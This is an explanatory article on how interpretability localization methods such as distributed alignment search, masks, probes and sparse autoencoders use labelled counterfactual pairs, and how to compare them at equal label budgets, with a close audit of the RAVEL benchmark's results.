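# Comparing interpretability localization methods at equal numbers of labelled counterfactual pairs

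## Localization methods and what they learn from

A localization method picks out the neurons, directions or dictionary features in a language model's activations that carry a given concept. Activations are the numbers a model computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. Llama2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at each of its 32 layers. If the model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe", some part of those vectors must carry information about the continent. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks reach their outputs, use localization methods to find that part.

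Individual neurons help represent many concepts at once, so looking for a single "continent neuron" rarely works. Localization methods therefore search for sets of neurons, or for directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. The methods also differ in their training data. Some train on pairs of prompts labelled with the answer the model should give after an experimental change. Others train on ordinary class labels, such as "Asia" for Tokyo, and still others learn mostly from unlabelled text. Several benchmarks rank these methods, but a ranking is hard to interpret when the methods had different numbers of labels to learn from, and few published comparisons vary that number.

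### Copying Tokyo into Paris

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests localization methods with an experiment on cities. An investigator runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records one layer's activation at the last token of the city's name. The investigator then runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but overwrites part of the activation for Paris with the corresponding part from the Tokyo run. If the model now answers "Asia" instead of "Europe", that is evidence that the copied part encodes the city's continent.

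In a second run, the investigator checks whether the same part of the Tokyo activation also carries other information by copying it into the prompt "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the copied part also carries the language, and perhaps the whole identity of the city.

The prompt about Paris is the base input, whose processing the investigator alters, and the sentence about Tokyo is the source input, which supplies the replacement value. An interchange intervention runs the model on the base input but sets part of its activation to the value it has on the source input. Many papers call this activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of these methods, proposes treating the two terms as synonyms. Researchers can also set activations to zero or add noise, but an interchange intervention has the advantage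 that it uses a value the model actually produces for some text.

To score the experiment, the investigator needs to know in advance what the model should answer. A labelled counterfactual pair consists of a base input, a source input, and the answer the model should give to the base input when the concept takes its value from the source input. This answer depends on the concept under study as well as on the two inputs. With the Tokyo sentence as the source, the expected answers to the two Paris prompts are "Asia" and "French" if the concept is continent, but "Europe" and "Japanese" if it is language.

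The label therefore depends on a hypothesis about the intermediate steps the model takes to reach its answer. For example, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for several kinds of interpretability method, suppose that a model adding two-digit numbers keeps track of whether to carry a one. They use "17+25=" as the base, which needs a carry, and "30+47=" as the source, which does not. Copying only the source's "no carry" into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32. The label 32, which is not the correct answer to either sum, comes from running a small program, called a causal model, on the base with its carry variable set to "no carry".

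Once such a program exists, it can label as many pairs as the available inputs allow. For facts about cities, the investigator also needs a correct table of continents and languages, and a model that produces the correct answers. Mueller and colleagues discard every example in which the model answers the base or the source incorrectly, because otherwise they could not tell whether a wrong answer came from a failed intervention or from the model lacking the fact.

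Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the model gives the expected counterfactual answer:

accuracy = (pairs on which the altered model gives the expected answer) / (pairs tested)

A score of 100% means that the chosen part of the activation behaves, on those pairs, exactly as the hypothesis requires. Lower scores need to be compared with a baseline, such as the 50% that guessing gives in a task with two equally common answers. Some pairs are also too easy. If the original city is in Europe and the activation is copied from a prompt about Rome instead of Tokyo, the expected continent is still Europe, so a method that copies nothing passes.

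### Distributed alignment search

A supervised subspace method trains on labelled examples to learn a linear subspace, which is a small set of directions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main one, distributed alignment search (DAS). Earlier work of this kind searched through groups of neurons by brute force.

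A tiny network from their paper shows why directions can succeed where neurons fail. It receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output True only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold

H₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

H₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

and the output is True when H₁ + H₂ − 1.8 is above zero. The network gets all four possible inputs right. Suppose now that the concept to locate is the value of x₁. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Copying the source's x₁ into the base should make both inputs 1, so the expected answer is True. Copying H₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network outputs False. Copying H₂ fails on the same pair. Copying both neurons works here, but it replaces x₂ along with x₁, and so gives the wrong answer when the base is (1, 0). No choice of neurons passes every test. Yet if one rotates the vector (H₁, H₂) back by 20°,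 its first coordinate is exactly x₁, and copying that coordinate gives the right answer for every pair.

DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers so as to reduce an error. Geiger and colleagues learned a full rotation matrix. Later implementations, including the one that Huang and colleagues use, learn only the k directions that matter. These form the rows of a matrix W, and they are orthonormal: each has length one and stands at right angles to the others. For every labelled counterfactual pair in the training set, the procedure records the activation h_source from the source input and the activation h_base from the base input, and combines them:

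h_new = (I − WᵀW) h_base + WᵀW h_source

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Multiplying a vector by WᵀW keeps only the part that lies in the subspace, and multiplying by I − WᵀW keeps everything else. So h_new has the source's value inside the subspace and the base's value outside it. The model then finishes its computation from h_new, and the procedure measures the cross-entropy loss on the counterfactual answer:

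loss = −log p(counterfactual answer | base input, with h_new in place of h_base)

The loss is small when the model gives high probability to "Asia" for the Paris prompt. Training changes W and leaves the language model's weights frozen, so DAS can only find ways to use what the model already computes.

This loss includes the counterfactual answer, so DAS needs at least one labelled counterfactual pair for every training step. Choosing the subspace size k may also require labels. Huang and colleagues try 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions and keep the size that scores best on a separate development set. In Llama2-7B, a W with 512 directions contains about 2.1 million numbers. Mueller and colleagues instead fix the size for each concept, using 16 dimensions for the carried 1 and half the dimensions of the full vector for the identity of an answer token. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces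 Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the size during training, which avoids the manual search.

In its first experiments, DAS performed much better than neuron-based alignment. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to classify whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) both count as True. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether the objects in each pair match. DAS found subspaces for these two intermediate results with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, compared with 60% for the best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons and 73% for the neuron-aligned version closest to the DAS solution. However, these accuracies were measured on training data and are the best of three runs.

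A control experiment in the same paper gives a reason to require held-out pairs. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random, untrained networks that performed the task at chance. DAS could not raise interchange intervention accuracy at all in small networks, but accuracy rose as the hidden layer grew to orders of magnitude more neurons than the 16-dimensional input. They take the result as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviours from random structure. It also suggests that, with a large enough search space, DAS can find something to fit even when the network has learned nothing.

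### Masks over existing dimensions

A mask method keeps the dimensions it starts with and learns which of them to swap. In differential binary masking (DBM), every dimension of the activation has its own adjustable number, and the vector m collects these numbers. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, the combined activation is

h_new = (1 − σ(m/T)) ∘ h_base + σ(m/T) ∘ h_source

where ∘ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so each entry of σ(m/T) acts as a dial: at 0 the dimension keeps its base value and at 1 it takes the source value. The loss is again cross-entropy on the counterfactual answer, plus a penalty λ‖m‖₁ on the size of the entries of m, which favours masks that swap few dimensions. T is a temperature. Lowering it during training pushes the dials towards 0 or 1, and at the end the method keeps the dimensions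 whose dials stand close to 1.

A finished mask is a special case of the subspace that DAS learns, where each row of W points along a single existing dimension. On the tiny network above, a mask over H₁ and H₂ cannot reach full accuracy with any number of training pairs. But training a mask involves far fewer parameters, 4,096 in Llama2-7B compared with 2.1 million for a 512-dimensional DAS subspace.

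Masks can also cover units other than neurons. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) trains a mask over 1,640 whole components of a model (the attention heads and MLP blocks that make up each layer) on only 90 examples. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), the mask covers singular vectors, directions that a standard matrix decomposition extracts from the activations. Training raises the model's score for the counterfactual answer while penalizing the sum of the mask, and the researchers then round each entry to 0 or 1. Mueller and colleagues train masks over neurons, principal components and dictionary features. Like DAS, all of these methods use the answer the model should give under intervention as the training signal.

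### Probes and class averages

A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a concept's value from activations. The training set contains single texts with class labels and no pairs. For a yes-or-no concept such as "this city is in Asia", the probe is a vector w with the same number of entries as the activation h. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, train it to minimise binary cross-entropy:

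loss = −[ y log σ(h·w) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(h·w)) ]

Here y is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it does not, and h·w is a dot product, which σ turns into a probability. The language model runs once on each text to produce h. Training does not use the model's answers or require the model to complete a modified computation.

A probe can still be used for an interchange intervention. For a concept with two values, *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark on linguistic tasks, uses the probe's weight vector as a one-dimensional subspace and swaps the activation along it. For a concept with more values, such as the continent, a linear probe has a weight vector for each class. *Causal Abstraction* describes the general method, which is to find orthonormal directions that span the same space as the weight vectors and treat that space as the subspace that localizes the concept. These directions can serve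 as W in the DAS formula, so the intervention is the same as in DAS except for how W is found.

Information can be present in an activation without the model using it. A layer might encode the continent while the model takes its answer from somewhere else. A probe on that layer would classify well, but swapping the probe's subspace between inputs would not change the model's answer. *Causal Abstraction* warns that successful probing does not guarantee that the probed information plays a causal role in the model's behaviour.

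Huang and colleagues use an adversarial probe, which comes closer to locating all of the information about a concept. It trains a linear classifier θ to predict the city's attribute from (I − WᵀW)h, the activation with the subspace W removed, and trains W to make the classifier fail. The labels are still attribute values for single texts, and the objective still does not include the model's response to an intervention.

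Difference-in-means uses the same kind of label with no training loop at all. It averages the activations of the texts that have the concept, averages those of the texts that lack it, and subtracts:

w = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without the concept)

Wu and colleagues scale the result to length one and use h·w as a detection score. *CausalGym* uses such a direction for one-dimensional interchange interventions, just as it uses a probe's direction. The method uses the class labels only to sort the texts into two groups. It optimises nothing after that, so it cannot search for any other direction that might change the model's answers more reliably.

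### Sparse autoencoders and feature selection

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. An encoder turns the activation h into a longer list of feature values f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of h:

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

h ≈ W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that many features can be completely inactive for a given text. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise

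loss = ‖h − (W₂f + b₂)‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

in which the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises the total activity of the features, and λ sets the balance between them. The hope is that a dictionary built under this pressure will contain features that each correspond to one recognisable concept. Neither term mentions a concept, however.

Huang and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity, such as cities. These SAEs mapped Llama2-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations to 16,384 features. Wu and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues used SAEs that others had trained and released publicly, such as those in GemmaScope for Google's Gemma models.

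The result is a dictionary of unnamed features, and someone has to decide which of them stand for "continent". This feature selection is usually the step that needs labels. Huang and colleagues use class labels to train a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the feature values, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, and keep the features whose weights exceed a threshold. Mueller and colleagues use labelled counterfactual pairs to learn a DBM mask over the features. Wu and colleagues test two methods. The first uses descriptions of the features written by a language model, and picks the feature whose description names the concept. The second, SAE-A, scores every feature on the labelled texts that the probe also trains on, and picks the one that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Principal component analysis, an older technique that finds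 the directions along which activations vary most, also learns its directions without labels and then needs a selection step.

For an interchange intervention with an SAE, the investigator encodes the base and source activations, replaces the selected features of the base with those of the source, and decodes the result. The decoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly, so the procedure alters the model slightly even when no feature changes. Mueller and colleagues correct for this by adding back the base input's reconstruction error. Huang and colleagues caution that larger errors make the method less faithful to the model under study. DAS and masks over neurons have no reconstruction error because they leave everything outside the swapped part unchanged.

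### Where the labels enter

| Method | What it learns | Labels it uses | Step that uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | k orthonormal directions | Counterfactual answers for pairs | Training the directions, and often choosing k |
| DBM | A mask over existing dimensions | Counterfactual answers for pairs | Training the mask |
| Linear probe | One weight vector, or one per class | Class labels for single texts | Training the classifier |
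| Difference-in-means | One direction | Class labels for single texts | Sorting texts before averaging |
| SAE | A dictionary of features | None for the dictionary; class labels or pairs for choosing features | Feature selection |

How to add up these different kinds of label is a separate problem, but the imbalance between methods is clear without counting them. When a benchmark ranks methods by interchange intervention accuracy, DAS and DBM have already trained on a smooth version of that metric. A probe has trained on a related quantity, and an SAE's dictionary has trained on neither. The training sets can also be large. Mueller and colleagues train on roughly 300 examples for one task and roughly 30,000 for others.

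If DAS is trained on thousands of labelled pairs and outscores a method that used none, the reason may be that a learned subspace suits the way the model stores the concept. It may equally be that the pairs supplied information any method could have used. One way to separate these explanations is to remove the pairs and measure how far the score falls, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does. Most comparisons report only the final scores, which are not enough to distinguish the two.

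## What counts as a label, and how to equalise it

A method's label budget is all the labelled information it uses for training, feature selection and tuning. Comparing methods at equal budgets requires a rule for counting labels, because two methods can have equal budgets under one rule and budgets that differ almost fifty-fold under another. Counting one label per training example does not work when one method trains on pairs and another on single texts.

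### From 50 cities to 2,450 pairs

Suppose an investigator knows the continents of 50 cities. A probe can train on 50 labelled texts, one for each city. DAS trains on ordered pairs, because copying Tokyo into Paris is a different experiment from copying Paris into Tokyo. Each of the 50 cities can be the base, with any of the other 49 as the source:

50 × 49 = 2,450 labelled counterfactual pairs

The 49 pairs with Tokyo as their source all use the same geographical fact, that Tokyo is in Asia. Each extra pair shows how the model responds when part of Tokyo's activation is placed in a different context, which takes computing time to measure but no further labelling.

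Some of the 2,450 pairs are of little use because both cities are on the same continent, so the pair cannot test a change of continent. With ten cities on each of five continents, 5 × 10 × 9 = 450 pairs share a continent and 2,000 remain. With 30 cities in Europe and five on each of four other continents, only 1,500 remain. The same number of facts can therefore yield quite different numbers of useful pairs.

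Rewording the prompts multiplies the number of pairs again. If the investigator writes ten prompts about each of the 50 cities, there are 500 labelled inputs. Each can be paired with the 490 prompts about other cities, which makes 245,000 pairs, but the labels still come from 50 facts.

A check by Huang and colleagues suggests that new wordings are a poor substitute for new facts. They trained linear classifiers to predict the attributes of cities from Llama2-7B's activations. For latitude, the classifier was right on 18% of cities it had not seen in training, but on 100% when familiar cities appeared in new prompts. For continent, the figures were 96% and 100%. A training set can therefore contain many labelled inputs without the facts needed to classify a new city.

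### Four units

| Unit | The 50 cities, ten prompts each | Comparison it makes fair | Methods it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 245,000 | DAS against masks, since both train on pairs | Probes, if they get one labelled text for every pair |
| Distinct labelled inputs | 500 | Methods that draw on one fixed set of prompts | DAS and masks, which reuse each input in many pairs |
| Distinct facts | 50 | Methods for concepts that someone has to look up | DAS and masks, and any method that gains from rewording |
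| Cost of labelling | The price of looking up 50 continents | Methods competing for one project's money | Methods that can use automatic labels |

The number of pairs is the easiest unit to report, but it is hard to interpret because pairs can share examples. Eight cities are enough to make 56 ordered pairs, while 50 pairs with no city in common would need 100 cities. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* reports that the MIB benchmark's list of training pairs for a multiple-choice task uses only 108 of the 383 eligible prompts as bases. In that experiment, a wider pool of source prompts mattered more than careful pairing.

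Counting facts avoids the problem for cities, but it makes little sense for arithmetic, where one short program labels every sum. The number of distinct prompts is a better unit for such tasks.

Someone choosing a method for a project cares about the cost of labels, which varies widely. Wu and colleagues had a language model write their training texts for less than $0.00006 each, so the 144 texts for one concept cost less than a cent. At that price, there is little reason to prefer a method because it needs fewer labels. Needing fewer labels matters more for concepts that a language model cannot recognise reliably, or that only an expert can judge.

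A comparison can also avoid using a single unit. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* separately lists whether each method needs the investigator to supply a model of the task, a target for the intervention, a way of pairing prompts, and correct answers, and argues that these requirements differ in kind as well as in quantity. This is a reasonable objection to any one total, but a graph needs a single quantity on its horizontal axis. For concepts like the continent, the number of distinct facts is probably the best choice, with the number of prompts and pairs stated alongside.

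### 3,584 training pairs from 70 prompts

A recent DAS study shows how much these units can differ. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They covered months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. For each task, they sampled 4,096 pairs of prompts, trained DAS on 3,584 and tested it on the remaining 512.

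A causal model supplies the labels. Suppose the base prompt is "one month after July" and the source prompt is "three months after January". Copying the source's starting month into the base should change the answer to February, copying its offset should give October, and copying its result should give April. One pair of prompts therefore yields three labels, one for each concept, without manual annotation.

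All four tasks have 3,584 training pairs, but these are built from very different numbers of prompts. The weekday task has 98 prompts (seven days and 14 offsets), and Feucht and colleagues kept only the 70 (71.4%) that the model answers correctly. These allow 70 × 69 = 4,830 ordered pairs, so the training set covers a large share of all possible pairs, and each prompt is the source in about 51 training pairs on average. For addition, the model answers about 9,720 of 10,000 prompts correctly, which allows about 94 million pairs.

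The 512 weekday test pairs are also less independent than their number suggests. They recombine the same 70 prompts, because the researchers set aside random pairs rather than random prompts. The best DAS subspace for the starting day reached 98.7% interchange intervention accuracy, compared with 61.7% for the first number in an addition. Repeated prompts may explain part of that gap, but the difference in tasks may too, since the first number has 100 possible values and the weekday has seven.

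### Labels that are easy to miss

Training is only one of the steps that use labels. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) made this argument about image models, before the current work on language models, in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*. They studied disentanglement, which aims to learn representations whose separate dimensions hold separate properties of an image. Methods that learned without labels gave very uneven results, and researchers sometimes picked the good runs by eye. Locatello and colleagues argued that "such supervision should be made explicit".

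They trained groups of 36 models without labels, using six random seeds for each of six settings, then chose the best model in each group using 100 or 1,000 labelled images. A hundred labels were between 0.01% and 0.5% of each dataset, and were enough to identify good models with some of the scoring measures. Making 10% of the labels random did little harm.

Locatello and colleagues found that, with 100 labels, using 90% for training and 10% for model selection beat using all of them for selection in 70.5% of trials. Labels used for selection should therefore count toward a method's total, and two methods with equal totals may still perform differently because one uses its labels better.

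Language-model studies most often omit the labels used to select features. Huang and colleagues list the supervision for their SAE and for principal component analysis as "None" in their results, although they used attribute labels to choose the features of both. In the study by Wu and colleagues, SAE-A should be recorded as using the same 144 texts as the probe. Their plain SAE uses none of those texts, but it relies on feature descriptions, which are also a form of machine labelling.

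Tuning also uses labels. In one of their two settings, Huang and colleagues put half of the cities in the training set, a quarter in the development set and a quarter in the test set. They use the development set to choose the rank of DAS, which adds half as many labelled cities as the training set contains. They then evaluate every layer and report the highest test score, so they also use the test labels to choose the layer. Feucht and colleagues choose their training settings from 18 combinations on the weekday task, and they also report the subspace size with the best test accuracy.

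*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) is clearer about how many labels it used. To locate a carry in four-digit problems, it used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for tuning and 64 for the final evaluation. It compared random seeds on the tuning pairs and fixed the intervention before the final test. The label budget therefore includes both the training and tuning pairs, for a total of 1,280. The 64 evaluation pairs don't count towards it because they influenced no choices, but with so few, a single pair changes the score by 1.6 percentage points.

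Huang and colleagues' multi-task variant of DAS needs labels for attributes other than the target. For example, intervening on the subspace for a city's continent must change the continent but not the city's language, country or other attributes, so the training set includes prompts about those attributes, with the answers that should stay the same. Cities have six attributes in RAVEL, so training on 50 cities can use 300 facts, while ordinary DAS would use 50. These extra labels may account for some or all of any advantage over ordinary DAS.

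Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly uses labels before training starts. Finding the 70 weekday prompts that Llama-3.1-8B gets right requires the answers to all 98. Mueller and colleagues filter in the same way. In the multiple-choice tasks, they also intervene at the token of the correct option's letter, among other places, which requires knowing the correct answer. These labels usually help every method equally, so they matter less for a ranking than for the claim that a method would work without labels.

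The last entry concerns steering, which adds a multiple of a concept's direction to the activations to make the model write about the concept. Wu and colleagues try 14 strengths on ten instructions per concept, pick the best strength on five of the instructions, and evaluate it on the other five. A language model gives each output three scores. Choosing the strength for one concept therefore takes 14 × 5 = 70 outputs and 210 scores, while the method itself may have trained on only 144 labelled texts. All the steering methods go through this procedure, so it does not bias the comparison among them. The prompting and finetuning baselines have no strength to choose, so they need no scores for this step.

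### When the model supplies the answer

For some concepts, the investigator can get the expected answer from the unaltered model instead of looking it up. For example, if an intervention replaces Paris's continent with Tokyo's, the expected answer is the one the unaltered model gives when prompted for Tokyo's continent. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* generalises this method. The investigator lists the possible answers and states how an answer should move from source to base. The unaltered model's probabilities for the listed answers are then the training target.

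In a multiple-choice question, the list is the option letters in order. If the model's top choice in the source question is the fourth option, the target for the base question is the letter of the base question's fourth option. Setting this target doesn't require knowing the correct answer to either question.

Facts about cities take a little more work. A source such as "Tokyo is a large city" does not prompt the model for any attribute, so the investigator has to run one extra query per source and list the admissible values. The method also requires the model's probabilities to be reasonably concentrated. On RAVEL they are spread out, and the method does worse than DAS with true labels.

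Labelling the carry in an addition is harder still. For 47 + 28, the two possible answers are 75 with the carry and 65 without it, and writing them down requires solving the problem. A program can do this for arithmetic with almost no effort, but that saves work in a different way from reading the answer off the model, and it requires such a program.

If a comparison doesn't count labels taken from the model's own outputs for one method, it shouldn't count them for any method. If the model's answer "Asia" can label a counterfactual pair, it can also label a text for a probe. The true labels also add less than they appear to. Once a benchmark has discarded every input that the model gets wrong, the model's answer for Tokyo is the same as the true answer, so for simple swaps like this one the true labels are used only for filtering. When *Programmable Semantic Interventions* removed the filter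 on a multiple-choice task, accuracy fell from 90.2% to 89.3%.

### Should unlabelled text count?

An SAE needs few labels per concept partly because it has already been trained on a lot of text, such as the 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type that Huang and colleagues used. Researchers disagree about whether a comparison should count this text.

There is a case for leaving a dictionary's training text out of the label count, since nobody annotates it and one dictionary serves many concepts. A dictionary trained on the sentences about cities serves all six city attributes, and one trained on general text can serve thousands of concepts. Mueller and colleagues used ready-made SAEs in MIB, which required few extra resources. Every method also benefits from the much larger body of text used to train the language model, and no one counts that text against a probe.

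However, unlabelled text and computation are also resources, and they can affect the result most when labels are scarce. In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, a model that learned only from the few labelled images did worse than models that also used unlabelled ones. The text may also be selected using knowledge of the task. Huang and colleagues sampled only sentences that mention an entity from the training set, so the SAE's training already depended on a list of relevant cities.

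Training compute does not settle the matter, because the papers disagree about which methods need less of it. Wu and colleagues consider supervised methods to need much less than SAEs, though they concede that these methods require the investigator to know the concepts in advance. Huang and colleagues found that the small SAEs in RAVEL needed the least compute to train of the methods they tested. One pass over 100,000 examples took about 100 seconds once the activations had been stored, while the adversarial probe took an hour for 100 iterations.

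It is better to report the amount of unlabelled text separately, along with the number of concepts that share it, because adding sentences to labels would give a meaningless total. Supervised methods can also use unlabelled activations. For example, Feucht and colleagues start DAS from directions within the main principal components of the training activations, and this initialisation needs no labels.

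### One budget for three methods

The 50 cities can now be shared out equally. Suppose that ten lie on each of five continents and that the model knows all 50 continents. The investigator assigns 40 cities to training and ten to tuning, with the continents equally represented in both, and only then forms pairs. Splitting the cities first prevents a training city from reappearing in a tuning pair, as happens when one splits the pairs. The ledger then looks like this:

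| Entry | Linear probe | DAS | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 cities, as single texts | 40 cities, as 1,280 pairs | None |
| Feature selection | None | None | 40 cities, as single texts |
| Tuning | 10 cities, as 80 pairs | 10 cities, as 80 pairs | 10 cities, as 80 pairs |
| Total label budget | 50 facts | 50 facts | 50 facts |
| Unlabelled text | None | None | 100,000 sentences |

The pair counts exclude pairs of cities on the same continent. The investigator tunes all three methods on interchange intervention accuracy, the score used to compare them, because choosing the probe's layer by how well it classifies could put the probe at a disadvantage. Multi-task DAS would need its own column, with up to 250 additional facts about other attributes. If the model gave the wrong continent for some cities, the investigator would have to look up the continents of more than 50 cities to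 keep 50, and the ledger should include the discarded ones.

The final test uses cities held out from every method. Repeating the whole procedure with fewer and with more cities gives each method a learning curve of held-out performance against label budget.

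## RAVEL: three kinds of supervision on one dataset

The main results table of the RAVEL benchmark has a column for the kind of labels each method used, which few comparisons of localization methods report. Huang and colleagues divide the methods into those with no supervision, those that learn from attribute labels (such as the continent of Paris), and those that learn from counterfactual answers. They conclude from the scores that "more supervision results in higher performance". The strength of this evidence depends on what the benchmark rewards and which labels the column leaves out.

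### Five types of entity, split two ways

RAVEL covers five types of entity, with four to six attributes each. Some prompts ask for an attribute, either in a sentence ("Paris is in the continent of") or as a data record with an empty field. Others are Wikipedia sentences that mention an entity without asking about it. For the Llama2-7B version, Huang and colleagues kept the entities and prompt templates on which the model was most accurate, leaving 2,800 entities. The model answers between 94% and 97% of the remaining prompts correctly, depending on the entity type.

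| Entity type | Some of its attributes | Entities in the full dataset | Entities for Llama2-7B | Test pairs (Entity / Context) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, latitude | 3,552 | 800 | 15,000 / 33,000 |
| Nobel laureate | Field, birth year, gender | 928 | 600 | 9,000 / 23,000 |
| Verb | Past tense, definition | 986 | 600 | 12,000 / 20,000 |
| Physical object | Colour, size, texture | 563 | 400 | 4,000 / 6,000 |
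| Occupation | Duty, industry, gender bias | 799 | 400 | 10,000 / 16,000 |

The benchmark has two settings. The Entity setting splits the data by entity, so a method trains on 400 cities, tunes on 200 and is tested on 200 new ones. The Context setting splits the data by prompt template, so all 800 cities appear in both training and test, but with different wording. A method can therefore do well in the Context setting by learning facts about particular cities, but in the Entity setting it has to generalize to cities it has not seen.

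### Change the continent, keep the language

RAVEL's scores cover the two requirements from the Paris example, that the target attribute changes and the others do not:

Cause(A) = share of interventions after which the model gives the source's value of A

Iso(A) = average, over every other attribute B, of the share of interventions after which the model still gives the base's value of B

Disentangle(A) = ½ [Cause(A) + Iso(A)]

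Cause is the interchange intervention accuracy for the target attribute. When DAS targets the continent in the Entity setting, 86.4% of its interventions change the continent as intended. The other five attributes stay the same 67.3% of the time, so the Disentangle score is (86.4 + 67.3)/2 = 76.9. The overall score is the average of these scores over each type's attributes, and then over the five types.

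Under this formula, a method that copies nothing would score about 48 or slightly more. It leaves every answer as it was, so its Iso equals the model's ordinary accuracy, about 95%, and its Cause is close to zero unless the base and source happen to share a value. DBM has a similar result for laureates' birth years in the Context setting, with a Cause of 0.0, an Iso of 96.9 and a score of 48.5. Copying the whole activation is worse, with an overall score of about 40, because it changes the other attributes too.

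### An adversarial probe and a multi-task search

The method that learns from attribute labels is the adversarial probe, whose full name is the relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP). It comes from research on erasing concepts from activations, and its training objective is:

min over θ, max over W: Σ CE(θᵀ(I − WᵀW)h, value of A)

CE is the cross-entropy loss of the classifier θ. If training succeeds, a linear classifier can no longer recover the continent once W is removed, so W should hold all the linearly readable information about the continent. Swapping W between two cities should then swap the continent information too.

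In Llama2-7B, RLAP's continent subspace changes the answer in only 21.0% of interventions on unseen cities, compared with 86.4% for DAS. One likely reason is that the model does not take its answer from the directions most useful to a classifier. Subspace size may also have contributed. Huang and colleagues chose the size with the best Disentangle score, which can favour a small subspace that disturbs little. RLAP's Iso of 89.4 for the continent is consistent with this.

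Multi-task DAS (MDAS), which Huang and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, adds a second term to the DAS loss:

loss = L_Cause(A) + average over every other attribute B of L_Iso(B)

L_Cause is the ordinary DAS loss, and L_Iso is small when the model keeps the base's value of B. The two terms have equal weight and correspond to the two halves of the Disentangle score, so MDAS trains on a smooth version of the benchmark's metric, while ordinary DAS trains on only half of it.

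MDAS beats DAS by 3.6 points in the Entity setting and 8.3 in the Context setting. MDBM, which makes the same change to DBM, beats DBM by 1.5 and 4.1 points. Either the extra labels MDAS needs or its better-matched objective could explain its gain, and RAVEL has no run that separates them. An experiment could equalize the number of facts by giving DAS the continents of 400 cities and MDAS all six attributes of about 67 cities.

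### Auditing the supervision column

| Method | Supervision, as Huang and colleagues list it | Labels from the training set | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | None | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | None | Attribute values, to choose components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE | None | Attribute values, to choose features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| RLAP | Attribute | Attribute values, to train the subspace | 48.8 | 50.9 |
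| DBM | Counterfactual | Answers for the target attribute | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| MDBM | Counterfactual | Answers for all attributes | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Counterfactual | Answers for the target attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| MDAS | Counterfactual | Answers for all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE and RLAP both used attribute labels, but the SAE used them at a different step, to select features. Their scores differ by 0.2 points in the Entity setting and 4.1 in the Context setting. These differences compare two ways of using the labels, and because both methods had labels, they don't show how much having them helps.

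Huang and colleagues tuned every method's settings by its score on the development set. That score measures interventions, so computing it requires counterfactual answers for the target attribute and for the other attributes. The SAE and RLAP therefore used some counterfactual supervision in tuning, though none in training. It is less clear whether they also used the test labels to choose the layer, because an appendix names layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other types.

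The SAE and RLAP also score about the same as the estimate for copying nothing. They change the model's answers, but on average they lose about as much in Iso as they gain in Cause. For example, on the past tense of unseen verbs, the SAE has a Cause of 87.3 and an Iso of 15.4.

### Where the order changes

The overall averages rise roughly with the amount of supervision in the column. The scores for individual entity types are less orderly, as the Context setting shows:

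| Entity type | SAE | RLAP | DBM | DAS | MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 50.4 | 48.5 | 51.8 | 58.0 | 70.6 |
| Nobel laureate | 42.0 | 60.1 | 56.0 | 46.5 | 69.2 |
| Verb | 44.8 | 40.0 | 42.0 | 53.9 | 53.8 |
| Physical object | 54.9 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 73.4 |
| Occupation | 42.0 | 49.1 | 41.7 | 56.6 | 60.9 |

On laureates, RLAP beats DAS by 13.6 points, even though RLAP never trained on a counterfactual answer. On verbs, the SAE beats both RLAP and DBM. Each result comes from a single test run without error bars, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but the 13.6-point gap is large.

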